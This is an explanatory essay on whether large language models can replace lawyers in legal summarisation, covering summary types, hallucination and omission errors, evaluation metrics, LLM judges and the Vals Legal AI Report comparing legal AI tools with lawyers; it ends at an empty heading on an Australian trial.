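# Can large language models replace lawyers in legal summarisation? Evidence, failures and proposed remedies

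## What is a legal summary for, and what would replacing the lawyer mean?

Legal summarisation condenses legal documents, such as judgments, court filings, contracts, regulations and records of testimony, into shorter texts that people can read before the originals or instead of them. Lawyers, law students, court staff and specialist editors have long written these summaries by hand, and large language models now write many of them. These models are trained on large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. Some lawyers use a general-purpose model, while others use a legal AI tool, a commercial product that combines such a model with legal prompts, document handling and sometimes a legal database.

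The appeal of automating legal summaries is mostly that it could save time. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (Akter, Çano and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers and judges spending hours or days searching documents for a useful precedent. Writing the summaries is slow too. *Multi-LexSum* (Shen, Lo and colleagues, 2022) reports that an expert typically needs one to four hours to summarise a single civil rights lawsuit, and that an unusually complex one can take an experienced attorney ten hours or more.

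### Kinds of summary and their readers

A headnote is the summary at the top of a published judgment, called a syllabus in the United States Supreme Court. A lawyer researching a point of law reads it to decide whether the case is relevant and where in the judgment to look. ICLR, the official law reporting service for England and Wales, explains in *What's the difference between a "law report" and a "transcript"?* that a headnote usually gives the relevant facts and issues, then the word "Held", then the propositions of law. Magrath writes in *The art & craft of the headnote* that the first lesson for a new law reporter is that a headnote is "not a precis of the judgment", and that the most common fault of a poor one is redundant material.

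The history of a lawsuit is a different kind of summary because it covers a whole case file, including the complaint that opened the case, the motions, the orders and perhaps a settlement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse at the University of Michigan publishes such histories for researchers, journalists, policymakers and lawyers, some of whom use them as models when drafting their own filings or settlements. These readers need to know, in order, who sued whom, under which law, what they asked for and how the case ended. The Clearinghouse's writers work from a checklist of 16 facts, which Shen and colleagues reproduce. It runs from the filing date and the judge's name to the length of any court-supervised settlement. The writers also have to update a summary as the case proceeds, sometimes over decades.

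A deposition is the questioning of a witness under oath before trial. Its transcript often runs to hundreds of pages, and months may pass before anyone needs it again. Bucklin's *Deposition Summaries*, a chapter for practising lawyers, therefore calls for page and line numbers beside every item, so that the summary works as an index to the testimony. *Aspect Classification for Legal Depositions* (2020) points out that readers care most about the passages that bear on the claims in the case. They also need the summary to keep inconsistent answers separate, because a cross-examiner would most want to find those contradictions.

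Summaries of interview transcripts serve a similar purpose, but the material is less formal. The interview is a conversation with a client, a witness or a suspect, usually not under oath, and the transcript often has no numbered lines. The reader wants to decide what to ask next, or whether the account fits the other evidence. So the summary has to separate the speaker's own words from whatever the interviewer suggested, and it has to preserve the speaker's doubts, so that "I think it was Tuesday" does not become "it was Tuesday". Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) note in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* that researchers have largely overlooked legal meetings, depositions and court transcripts.

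The right content for a contract summary depends on which party the summary is for. *What to Read in a Contract?* (Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) presents a system for lease agreements that produces a separate summary for each party, drawn from that party's obligations, entitlements and prohibitions. A consumer choosing between phone companies instead needs to compare offers, so the European Commission's *Contract Summary Template* (2020) fixes the headings that telecoms providers must fill in, including price, internet speeds, and duration, renewal and termination.

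The conflict between readers is clearest in regulations. eCFR's *Preamble requirements*, a US federal rule, requires agencies to begin a proposed or final regulation with a summary, in simple language, of what they are doing, why, and the intended effect. *Model Preamble for a Proposed Rule* advises officials to leave out qualifications, exceptions and specific details. The resulting summary suits a member of the public deciding whether to comment, but it would be useless to a company's compliance lawyer, who may be looking for the exception. *A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) concludes that no single checklist of required content can serve all legal summaries.

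### The parts of a judgment

Judgments need particular care because they contain several kinds of statement with very different legal force. Law students learn to separate them by writing case briefs. The list in Loyola University New Orleans College of Law's *Reading and Briefing Cases* (2026) includes:

- the facts
- the procedural history, meaning what happened to the case in court before this decision
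- the issue, which is the legal question the court has to answer
- the holding, which is the court's answer
- the reasoning and the rules behind that answer
- any concurrence or dissent, where a judge agreed for different reasons or disagreed with the result.

A summary should keep each side's arguments separate. *LegalSeg* (2025), a collection of labelled Indian judgments, gives the petitioner's and the respondent's arguments different labels. The summary should also distinguish the holding from remarks that the decision does not depend on, which lawyers call *obiter dicta* ("things said in passing"). A holding can bind a later court, but *obiter dicta* can only persuade it.

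Judgments don't reliably mark which sentences state facts, arguments, reasoning or the result. For *HKJudge* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten graduate students of legal linguistics labelled every sentence in 4,000 Hong Kong criminal judgments, about 290,000 sentences. Roughly 60% of the labels were for facts and 28% for the court's reasoning. Only 3.64% were for the result, which is what a reader most needs. A party's argument and a judge's reasoning can use nearly the same words, and the annotators often had to work out who was speaking. The sentence "the notice was defective" could be the tenant's submission, the trial judge's finding or the appeal court's conclusion, and a summary that attributes it to the wrong speaker misstates the law of the case. Even after several rounds of training, the annotators sometimes struggled to tell whether a barrister was asserting something or admitting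 it on the defendant's behalf.

Appeals are another source of error because an appeal judgment normally recounts the ruling under appeal. A summary that confuses that ruling with the present court's may name the wrong winner. *Identification of Rhetorical Roles of Sentences in Indian Legal Judgments* (2019) uses separate labels for the lower court's ruling and the present court's.

Some developers build these divisions into their prompts. *CatLII is Back, Summarizing and Analyzing Case Law* describes a pilot, CatLII, in which the Canadian company Lexum had a language model summarise hundreds of leading cases by facts, procedural history, submissions, issues, disposition and reasons. Each element linked to the relevant paragraphs of the judgment.

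### How a summary gets written, and how it goes wrong

An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source document or documents, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new words. Akter and colleagues describe hybrid methods as selecting the important passages first and then rewriting them. Copying rules out invented sentences but not misleading ones, because a sentence copied from counsel's argument reads like a finding if the words "counsel submits that" are left out.

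Language models write abstractively unless someone tells them to copy. The model takes in the instructions and the source as one string of tokens (words or pieces of words), up to a maximum length called the context window. It computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the string, and repeats this until the summary is finished. The source strongly influences those probabilities, so the summary usually fits it, but the procedure does not guarantee that any given sentence matches a passage in the source. Some developers add a check for this afterwards.

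One kind of error in a legal summary is a hallucination, a statement that the source does not support. Another is an omission, where the summary leaves out something in the source that the reader needs. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a set of tests for legal AI systems, gives an example of each. In the first, the model outputs "the parties divorced by agreement", although the text it received does not mention such an agreement. In the second, the model omits the fact that a defendant is a state functionary, so its analysis leaves out a bribery charge.

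*LexAgentHallu* classifies both errors as hallucination, while *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark of judicial tasks, separates them. Separating them is useful in practice because a reader can check a doubtful sentence against the source, but has no sentence to check when the summary leaves something out.

Hallucinations can also be subtle. Farzi and colleagues describe a deposition summary that mentioned a life insurance policy with a value of $10 million. The witness's testimony supported the figure, but not that the policy was for life insurance. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) reports that models can make this kind of error even when given the authoritative legal text, misstating a case's holding or attributing a legal standard to the wrong authority.

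### Accuracy and completeness

These two errors correspond to the two standards for a legal summary. It should be accurate, containing nothing the source does not support, and complete, including everything its reader needs. Accuracy is the stricter standard. Frank Wagner wrote syllabuses as the US Supreme Court's Reporter of Decisions, and his *How Not to Write a Syllabus* (Wagner, 2013) treats accuracy as indispensable but does not require comprehensiveness. He observes that a syllabus covering every point would be almost as long as the opinion.

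Wagner's two cautionary tales are both about a human summariser, the nineteenth-century reporter J. C. Bancroft Davis. In 1906 the Court rejected a federal government argument based on one of Davis's syllabuses, because he had misinterpreted the scope of the decision. In the other case, Davis's syllabus for *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) stated that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The opinion does not address the question. The Chief Justice had announced the view in court before argument began, and afterwards left it to Davis whether to mention it. Later decisions cited the case for that rule. By the definition above this was a hallucination, even though Davis had reported the Chief Justice's remark correctly. A summary has to be judged against its source, because a true statement from elsewhere can still mislead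 people about what the source decided.

Completeness is harder to define because it depends on the reader. The Clearinghouse summarises many lawsuits at three lengths, averaging about 650, 130 and 25 words, and Shen and colleagues print all three for a discrimination case against Ford over an apprenticeship test. The long version includes the judges, the consolidation with a second lawsuit, a payment of $8.55 million, $1.1 million in legal fees, and 279 places on the eligibility list for apprenticeships. The one-sentence version includes the settlement, the money, the new selection process and the reason for it. That is complete for someone scanning a list of cases, but it omits nearly everything a lawyer negotiating a similar settlement would need.

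Shortening a summary can also make it less accurate. In the long version, Ford agrees to pay $8.55 million *and* to adopt a new selection process. In the one-sentence version, the settlement "resulted in Ford paying $8.55m to redesign its selection process", which wrongly implies that the money paid for the redesign. Experts wrote both versions, so a fair test of a language model has to allow for possible mistakes in the lawyer's summary.

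Experts also disagree about how much to include. Wagner recalls that Justices Stevens and Scalia pressed for shorter syllabuses, while Justice Ginsburg added facts and reasoning to the drafts she received. Ginsburg argued, and I think this is the central point, that busy judges and lawyers often have time to read nothing else.

 

The less likely readers are to open the source, the more the summary has to include. Magrath insists that a headnote is no substitute for the judgment, and it can be short as long as readers understand this. If they read it instead of the judgment, leaving material out becomes a fault.

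A fixed list of required facts does not cover everything a summary may need. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared expert-written lawsuit histories with a 26-item checklist and found that 78% of them also contained facts outside it, 6.8 on average. Completeness depends partly on judgement about the particular case, which also makes it awkward to score.

### Three meanings of "replace"

If a model writes the draft and a lawyer checks it, the model replaces less than it seems to, because the legal world has long separated drafting from approval. Wagner's office drafted the syllabus, and the chambers of the justice who wrote the majority opinion approved it. At the Clearinghouse, a second, more experienced lawyer or law student reviews every draft. Bucklin tells busy lawyers to hand deposition summaries to a legal assistant. In Kansas, by contrast, the state supreme court judge who delivers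 the opinion must also file the statement of the points decided, under the Kansas Legislature's *Syllabus of case* (2019). The model takes the place of the assistant or the student, and the test is whether checking and repairing its draft takes less effort than writing a good one. It may not, because a checker looking for omissions in a deposition summary may have to read the whole transcript, and the nine transcripts that Farzi and colleagues used averaged about 3,760 lines each.

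A stronger claim is that people can use the model's summary unchecked. Every error then reaches the reader, so the claim depends on how often the model errs and what the reader would have without it. A journalist who would otherwise have no summary of an obscure lawsuit may be better off with an imperfect one, but a lawyer advising a client on whether to settle may not be. In practice, checked and unchecked use can be hard to tell apart. Lexum supplies links to the judgment and advises legal professionals to assess accuracy themselves, so a summary goes unchecked if the reader doesn't follow the links.

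In the strongest sense, replacing the lawyer means that the model takes over responsibility for the summary. For example, Wagner recounts that when readers complained that a syllabus had misread an opinion, he took the complaint back to the justice's chambers, which reviewed and re-approved the text. Someone with authority was responsible for the text and could have changed it. Better accuracy would make that job easier, but a person would still have to do it, and professional rules restrict who that person can be.

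A model could pass one of these tests and fail another. It might draft deposition digests well enough to save a legal assistant an afternoon's work, yet miss one admission in fifty. A lawyer who checked the digest might catch the omission, but otherwise it would remain at trial. Even if the model missed no admissions, a client who lost money because of a bad summary would still need someone to hold accountable.

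## How is the quality of a legal summary measured?

Researchers usually score a machine summary against a reference summary that a human expert wrote from the same source. The most direct way is to break both summaries into separate facts and count the matches. Suppose the reference has 10 facts about a lawsuit and the model's summary has 8, of which 6 match. Precision is the share of the model's facts that match the reference, here 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the reference's facts that appear in the model's summary, here 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a summary with a single, correct fact would have perfect precision but a low F1.

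The two unmatched facts lower precision regardless of why they didn't match. One might be a hallucination and the other a true detail that the expert left out, such as the name of a second judge. Precision therefore doesn't measure hallucination. To measure that, someone has to check the unmatched facts against the source.

Recall depends on the expert's choices too, because it treats everything in the reference as necessary and correct. An accurate description of Ford's settlement would not match the expert's mistaken one-sentence version. Akter and colleagues recommend that human evaluators also ask whether a sentence matters to a reader with a particular goal, even if it is not in the reference. Only 9% of the studies they discuss used legal experts as evaluators.

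### Counting words

Splitting a text into facts takes judgement, so researchers have more often counted words. The standard measure, ROUGE, dates from 2004 and has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each version has its own precision, recall and F1.

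Suppose the reference contains "The tenant was not in breach of the lease" and the model writes "The tenant was in breach of the lease", reversing the finding. All eight of the model's words appear among the nine in the reference, so ROUGE-1 precision is 1.00, recall is 0.89 and F1 is 0.94. Even ROUGE-2, which is stricter, gives an F1 of 0.80. If the model had written "The lessee had honoured its obligations", it would have been right, but it would have shared only the word "the" with the reference and had a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.13. In a 500-word summary, a missing "not" would hardly change the score.

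BERTScore, introduced in 2019, is designed to compare meanings. A small language model called BERT converts each word into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, and words used in similar ways get similar numbers. A program then pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. Averaging over the summary's words gives precision, and averaging over the reference's words gives recall. With this method, "lessee" gets credit for matching "tenant". The missing "not" probably still lowers the score only slightly, because the other eight words have close counterparts and one bad match has little effect on the average.

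### Supreme Court syllabuses and law students

In *CASESUMM*, Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) compared these scores with the views of law students. They collected 25,600 US Supreme Court opinions from 1815 to 2019 with their official syllabuses, and tested GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral 7B on 622 of the modern opinions. Mistral 7B is a small open model, which they trained further on 5,455 opinions and their syllabuses. Both models are now several generations old, so the study is outdated as a test of models, but it is still good evidence about the scores.

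For comparison, the researchers scored two sets of human-written summaries in the same way. One set came from Oyez, a free public site. The other came from Westlaw, a paid research service for lawyers, and covered only 156 cases. The syllabuses they scored the summaries against averaged 750 words.

| Summary | Average words | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
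| Mistral, further trained | 447 | 63.3 | 43.1 | 48.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 321 | 71.2 | 37.1 | 45.1 | 64.6 |
| Oyez | 332 | 64.0 | 35.1 | 41.6 | 62.9 |
| Westlaw | 142 | 71.5 | 20.5 | 29.4 | 59.9 |

The small model scored highest on F1, and the summaries by Westlaw's professional editors scored lowest. Westlaw's summaries had the highest precision in the table, but at 142 words they couldn't contain most of the words in a 750-word syllabus. Summaries from another site, Justia, scored 0.97 out of 1 on ROUGE-1, but the researchers dropped them because they copied large parts of the syllabuses.

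Second- and third-year law students then read opinions and ranked five summaries of each: the syllabus and the four in the table. They didn't know where any summary came from. The criteria were whether a summary included everything relevant, whether it left out what was irrelevant, how clear it was, and whether it read like the work of an experienced lawyer. The students also reported false statements. Heddaya and colleagues do not state the number of students, but the median student read five cases. Together the students completed 57 readings of 33 cases, so the study covered about 165 distinct summaries. With a sample of that size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a rank or more.

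The students most often preferred GPT-4 Turbo, especially for clarity. The official syllabuses did better than the models only on accuracy, and GPT-4 Turbo was about level with them there. GPT-4 Turbo's advantage may come partly from its prompt, which specified language that an educated general audience could follow, whereas a syllabus is written for lawyers. Mistral scored highest on ROUGE and BERTScore but was the least accurate, and the students found at least one factual error in roughly 20% of its summaries.

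Some of Mistral's errors were easy to spot. It cited a case called "Sherbert v. Velelline", but the opinion cites *Sherbert v. Verner*. It described a suspect as held incommunicado for five or seven days after signing a statement, but the suspect had testified to being held until five or seven days after the arrest. In a death penalty case, it reported that the district court had ruled for the prisoner and found the Texas scheme unconstitutional, but that court had rejected all of the prisoner's grounds. GPT-4 Turbo's errors were harder to spot. In a case about misuse of the flag, it wrote that the Court had rejected the state's interest in preserving the flag as a national symbol. The Court had assumed, for the sake of argument, that the interest was valid, and had decided the case on another ground.

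The researchers measured how closely each automatic score matched the students' rankings, using a rank correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). The correlation for ROUGE-L was 0.57 for including everything relevant, 0.04 for clarity and −0.26 for leaving out what was irrelevant. The figures for BERTScore were 0.45, 0.01 and −0.11. Both scores therefore give some indication of whether a summary includes everything relevant, but a developer who chose a model on these scores alone would have picked the one that named the wrong winner in a death penalty case.

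### Scoring a lawsuit history with GAVEL-REF

Since ROUGE and BERTScore can't tell an important fact from a trivial one, some researchers now specify the facts in advance. The GAVEL-REF method, from Dou and colleagues, compares a model's history of a lawsuit with the one that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse published. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades another system's output, does most of the work:

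1. For each of the 26 checklist items, the judge lists what the model's summary reports and what the reference reports, with the supporting text. An item such as "court rulings" can have many values, and 76% of items had more than one.
2. The judge compares the two lists. If each has a single value, the summary gets 1 point when they are equal, 0.5 when one contains the other, and 0 when they differ. The judge matches longer lists entry by entry, so a summary that reports three rulings out of four gets partial credit.
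3. A program pools the values from all 26 items and computes precision, recall and F1. This F1 is the checklist score.
4. The judge takes the text that no checklist item covers, breaks it into facts (for example, that the case is closed), and compares those in the same way. This gives the residual score.
5. The judge rates how closely the two summaries resemble each other in jargon, order of events, sentence structure, formatting and citations, each from 1 to 5. The average, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, is the style score.

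The overall score is then

*S* = 0.9 × [(1 − *r*) × checklist + *r* × residual] + 0.1 × style

where *r* is the share of the reference's text that lies outside the checklist, 11% on average. At that value the checklist has about 80% of the weight, and residual facts and style have about 10% each. A summary with a checklist score of 60, a residual score of 10 and a style score of 70 would get 56 overall.

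Partial credit and residual facts improve on a plain checklist. But because the program pools the values, every value counts equally, and omitting a judge's name lowers a summary's score as much as omitting the ruling that ended the case. Precision also still has the weakness described earlier, so the 66.6% checklist precision of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the test, doesn't mean that a third of its facts were false.

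The style score measures resemblance to one publisher's house style. Under the Clearinghouse's rules, as Shen and colleagues describe them, writers use the past tense, avoid jargon, and describe people by their connection to the case ("individuals incarcerated in prison") as well as by their role in it. A good lawyer who followed other conventions would lose points. The effect is small because style has a weight of 10%, and Dou and colleagues found that changing the weight left the ranking of models stable.

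### Do the LLM judges agree with people?

Dou and colleagues used 160 hours of human work to check five possible judges: GPT-5 and four open models. Four US undergraduates, trained for the task, did the same tasks as the judges. The table below compares each judge with the students and, in the last column, the students with one another. Kappa and alpha measure agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

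| Job | Five LLM judges | Students with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting checklist items (score out of 100) | 61.9 to 72.2 | 83.6 |
| Comparing single values | accuracy 0.57 to 0.74 | kappa 0.57 |
| Matching lists of values | F1 0.80 to 0.85 | F1 0.82 |
| Extracting residual facts | F1 0.55 to 0.70 | one annotator only |
| Rating style | kappa −0.01 to 0.16 | alpha 0.32 |

The judges matched lists about as consistently as the students did. On style, the best judge was only a little better than chance, but the students barely agreed with one another either, so the task may be too vague to score. GPT-5 came first at extraction, but its lead may be inflated because the students, to save time, started from its extractions and corrected them. Any mistake they overlooked counted as agreement.

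The students read the summaries but not the case files. The exercise therefore tests whether an LLM judge compares two summaries as a careful undergraduate would. It does not show whether a higher-scoring summary is more useful to a lawyer.

Other evidence on LLM judges is mixed. Heddaya and colleagues tried G-Eval, a judge based on GPT-4, on the Supreme Court summaries. It followed the students' rankings for clarity better than ROUGE did, with correlations of up to 0.28, but did slightly worse on coverage. G-Eval also marked down Mistral's summaries, which ROUGE and BERTScore had failed to do. It gave them 3.1 out of 5 for consistency with the opinion, compared with 4.1 for the syllabuses and 4.4 for GPT-4 Turbo's summaries. A GPT-4 judge might favour GPT-4's writing, but the students also preferred GPT-4's summaries, so the study can't show whether the higher scores reflect bias or better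 summaries.

In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts rated 50 model-generated appeal judgments, and the researchers compared their ratings with an LLM judge's. The correlation was 0.77 for the verdict, 0.71 for logical reasoning and 0.63 for applying the law, but only 0.45 for consistency with the facts. This is worrying if the same pattern holds for summaries, where factual consistency matters most. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested LLM judges on a different task, deciding whether extracts from human rights cases explain the outcome. The judges reached at best fair agreement with one expert, over only 30 documents, and they often disagreed with each other about the same document. Newer judges still disagree with experts. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 graded 1,600 non-legal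 summaries, and both models had negative agreement with experts on fluency.

Human graders are not always a reliable standard either. In *BRIEFME*, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) had models condense each section of a Supreme Court brief into a one-line heading, and asked legal experts to check an LLM judge's ratings. The experts reached little consensus. Some gave reasons unrelated to the text, and the researchers suspected that some had used AI to do the work. A researcher on the team with a relevant background then scored the fairness of all the ratings without seeing which came from the LLM judge. For headings, the LLM judge averaged 4.6 out of 5, and the experts ranged from 2.4 to 4.2.

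This evidence is useful, although it relies on one person who was also part of the project. It matters because the same judge rated GPT-4o's headings at 4.3 and the advocates' headings at 4.0, even after the researchers had removed the human headings that the judge rated lowest.

### Rubrics, preferences and length

A checklist is one kind of rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. Rubrics are common in tests of legal AI, including the Vals AI comparison of legal tools with lawyers. The alternative is to show a lawyer two answers and ask which is better. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. Only some tasks were summaries, such as describing a credit agreement for a securities filing or charting a witness's statements from a deposition.

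The researchers needed answers whose order of quality they already knew, so they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions, varying depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. Then 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, graded the answers. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against Harvey's expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

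In direct comparisons, the lawyers chose the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put the pair in the intended order 54.2% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Direct comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring. The rubrics did poorly partly because about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Both answers mentioned the required point, or neither did, and the rubric could not credit the one that handled it better.

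Length seriously complicates the preference results. The better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which they kept the excellent answers but generated new versions of the weaker ones that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers made 300 new comparisons, and the rate at which they preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. Some of that may be legitimate, because a longer memo can contain more analysis. A preference for length is a bigger problem when judging summaries, because summarising is largely a matter of leaving things out.

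All eight LLM graders in the study also recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by applying the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended answer in 89.0% of comparisons, well above the lawyers, against 46.5% with the rubric. The length of the answers could account for much of its success in the comparisons too.

Even so, a rubric is more useful than a comparison for repairing a draft. A lawyer can act on "the settlement date is missing", but learns little from hearing that another summary is better. A sensible test of legal summaries would probably use a checklist to find omissions and comparisons between summaries of equal length to judge overall quality.

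### How far do lawyers agree?

These scores are only as reliable as the agreement among the lawyers behind them. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. Two lawyers judging the same task and the same pair of quality levels favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, though some of the disagreement arose because they usually saw different versions of the answers. In the 206 cases where more than one lawyer scored the same answer with the rubric, Yang and colleagues measured agreement at 0.44, which they call moderate.

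Lawyers seem to agree more when they check a summary for specific faults. The legal experts in *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) sorted summaries by type of problem and reached substantial agreement overall. They still differed somewhat on what counts as an error in legal reasoning, mostly because of inaccurate wording in the summaries. On one of the checks, they disagreed even about summaries made up entirely of sentences copied from the judgment. The researchers suggest that the judgments may be badly written, or that lawyers disagree about how to use some established legal terms.

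It is easier to agree that a sentence is wrong than to agree on which sentences a summary should include. For the same Supreme Court opinions, the syllabus written by the Court's own staff was about 750 words long, Oyez's summary about 330 and Westlaw's about 140. Oyez's summaries contained 35% of the syllabus's words and Westlaw's 21%. Much of these differences comes from writing for different readers and using different phrasing, so they exaggerate the disagreement over content. A better test would have several lawyers independently summarise the same case file for the same reader, then count the facts their summaries had in common. None of the studies described here did this.

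Without that figure, a single score is hard to interpret. Take the summary with a recall of 0.60 from the start of this section. If a second lawyer's summary would also contain only 6 or 7 of the first lawyer's 10 facts, the model has done about as well as a lawyer. If it would contain 9, the model is far behind. GAVEL-REF uses one reference per case, so it can rank models but can't show how far any of them falls short of a lawyer. The Supreme Court study does include human scores on the same scale. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than the human writers at Oyez, with a ROUGE-1 F1 of 45.1 out of 100 against their 41.6, though 45.1 would look poor without that comparison.

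## How do AI tools and lawyers compare on the same documents?

In the Vals Legal AI Report, which the US testing company Vals AI published in February 2025, independent lawyers and four legal AI tools summarised the same 20 documents under the same instructions. The lawyers included 50.3% of the facts that the law firms supplying the documents considered essential, while the AI tools included between 58.9% and 77.2%.

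### Twenty documents and 197 required facts

Eight law firms, including Reed Smith and McDermott Will & Emery, wrote the requests. Most asked for a summary of a whole document in a few paragraphs. Others were narrower, such as a request to summarise the change-of-control provisions in an investment contract. For each document, the firm also supplied either a model answer or the minimum facts that a perfect answer would contain. There were 197 required facts in total, about ten per summary. An LLM judge checked each summary for its required facts one at a time, and a respondent's score is the percentage of the 197 facts that its summaries included.

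| Respondent | Facts included, out of 197 | Score and published margin | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | 152 | 77.2% ± 3.0 | 71–83% |
| Harvey Assistant (Harvey) | 142 | 72.1% ± 3.2 | 66–78% |
| Oliver (Vecflow) | 123 | 62.4% ± 3.5 | 56–69% |
| Vincent AI (vLex) | 116 | 58.9% ± 3.5 | 52–66% |
| Lawyers | 99 | 50.3% ± 3.6 | 43–57% |

The counts and 95% ranges are calculated from the percentages Vals AI published. The published margins are one standard error, so the usual 95% range is about twice as wide. CoCounsel and Harvey scored well above the lawyers, but Vincent's 8.6-point lead could be due to chance. The true uncertainty in each score is probably larger than these ranges show, because the calculation treats the 197 facts as independent. They come from only 20 documents, and one very short summary can miss several facts at once.

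Cognia Law, an outsourced legal services company, supplied the lawyers. Vals AI asked for "average" lawyers with the right skills for the tasks, but does not report how many took part or their years of experience. The lawyers received the work as an ordinary client request and did not know they were being tested. They had two weeks, worked without generative AI, and received the same instructions as the tools. The wider study covered seven legal tasks, and some of its documents were 100 to 900 pages long.

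The tools were commercial products, each built on several models. CoCounsel used models from the GPT and Gemini series, and Oliver used Meta's Llama models alongside OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Harvey made 30 to 1,500 model calls for each query. The tools answered six to 80 times faster than the lawyers. They used technology from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what the same products can do now.

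One of the 20 documents was a US rule, over 100 pages long, that extended anti-money-laundering duties to investment advisers. The task was to summarise the new filing requirements in one paragraph. Vals AI prints one answer, apparently the lawyers', which lists the two classes of adviser affected, the 30-day deadline for reporting suspicious activity, and the $10,000 threshold for a separate report on currency transactions. It scored 75% because it omitted the $5,000 threshold for reporting suspicious activity. The deduction seems fair, because a compliance officer who read only this paragraph might assume that the $10,000 threshold applied to both reports. Only Harvey produced a perfect answer, and the other tools commonly left out the $5,000 threshold too.

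### How much of the gap is real?

The lawyers wrote the shortest answers, and Vals AI found that longer answers tended to score higher. In a related task, one question was whether a contract could be terminated for breach. The lawyers correctly answered that it could, but left out the cure period, the time a party has to fix a breach before the contract can be terminated. All four tools mentioned it. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers may have kept their answers short because they lacked information they would normally have, such as who would read the document and what risks the client cared about. They may therefore have scored lower partly because they guessed wrongly how much detail an unknown client wanted.

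The results for chronologies support this explanation. Lawyers scored 80.2% at extracting dated events from ten documents, level with Harvey and ahead of CoCounsel (78.0%) and Oliver (66.9%). The instructions may explain their score, because a request to list every key date with a note of what happened tells the writer how much to include. The lawyers also spent more time on the chronologies than on any other task. Vals AI instead suggests that practising lawyers find it easier to judge which events are relevant, but summarising also depends on judging relevance, and the lawyers scored only 50.3% on that task.

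Length doesn't explain all of the results. Oliver generally gave the longest answers in the study but came third for summaries, while CoCounsel came first with summaries that were often short. Some of the lawyers' mistakes were plainly reading errors. One question asked how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the former chief executive of Theranos, at a deposition. Page 2 of the transcript lists three, which is the answer the lawyers in the study gave. On page 14, two lawyers for the company say they also represent Holmes, so the right answer is five, which only Vincent found. Across 30 questions about transcripts, the lawyers scored 53.7%, Vincent 64.8% and Harvey 77.8%.

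A more serious problem is that the summarisation score counts only required facts. It is a form of recall, although Vals AI calls it accuracy, and the published method includes no deduction for false additions. A summary could contain all ten required facts and an invented eleventh, and still score 100%. False additions did appear in one of the contract tasks, where respondents had to identify the changes in a marked-up licence agreement with only one new clause. The lawyers found it easily. Harvey's long answer included the new clause, but also listed many changes that nobody had made. A count of required facts would give both answers the same mark. The study is therefore evidence that the tools' summaries were more complete than the lawyers', but it provides almost no evidence about which contained more hallucinations.

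The use of an LLM judge is a smaller worry. Vals AI accepts that the judge can't replace an expert grader and reports a second review of the failing marks. That review would have helped the lawyers most, since they had the most failing marks, but it would not have caught facts that the judge wrongly credited. Still, CoCounsel included 53 more required facts than the lawyers. The judge's mistakes could explain a lead that large only if they were frequent and nearly always favoured CoCounsel.

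The law firms' answers are also only one opinion of what each summary needed, as Vals AI acknowledges. This probably lowered every score, and it isn't obvious that it favoured the tools, but it does change what the 50.3% means. The lawyers who set the standard could decide what each summary was for, unlike the lawyers in the test. The result therefore compares AI tools with outside lawyers who had only a bare instruction. It doesn't show how an associate at one of the eight firms would have done on a familiar matter.

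Vendors could withdraw from any task before publication. The legal technology site LawSites reports that LexisNexis withdrew its product from every task except legal research, including summarisation, after the report was written. A vendor with a low score has the most reason to withdraw, so the finding that every tool beat the lawyers applies only to the four whose vendors did not. Vals AI also discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers, without naming them. Neither fact gives a reason to doubt the large leads of CoCounsel and Harvey in particular, because law firms, which are potential buyers of these products, supplied the questions and required facts.

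These objections narrow the result, but two of the tools still included considerably more of the required facts than competent outside lawyers who had the same instructions and no further context. The best tool missed 45 of the 197 facts, or more than two per summary, and the firms intended the list as a minimum. Vals AI concludes that lawyers can use such tools for summarising "with high confidence", but the scores better support its recommendation to read the document more carefully afterwards.

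### The Australian trial

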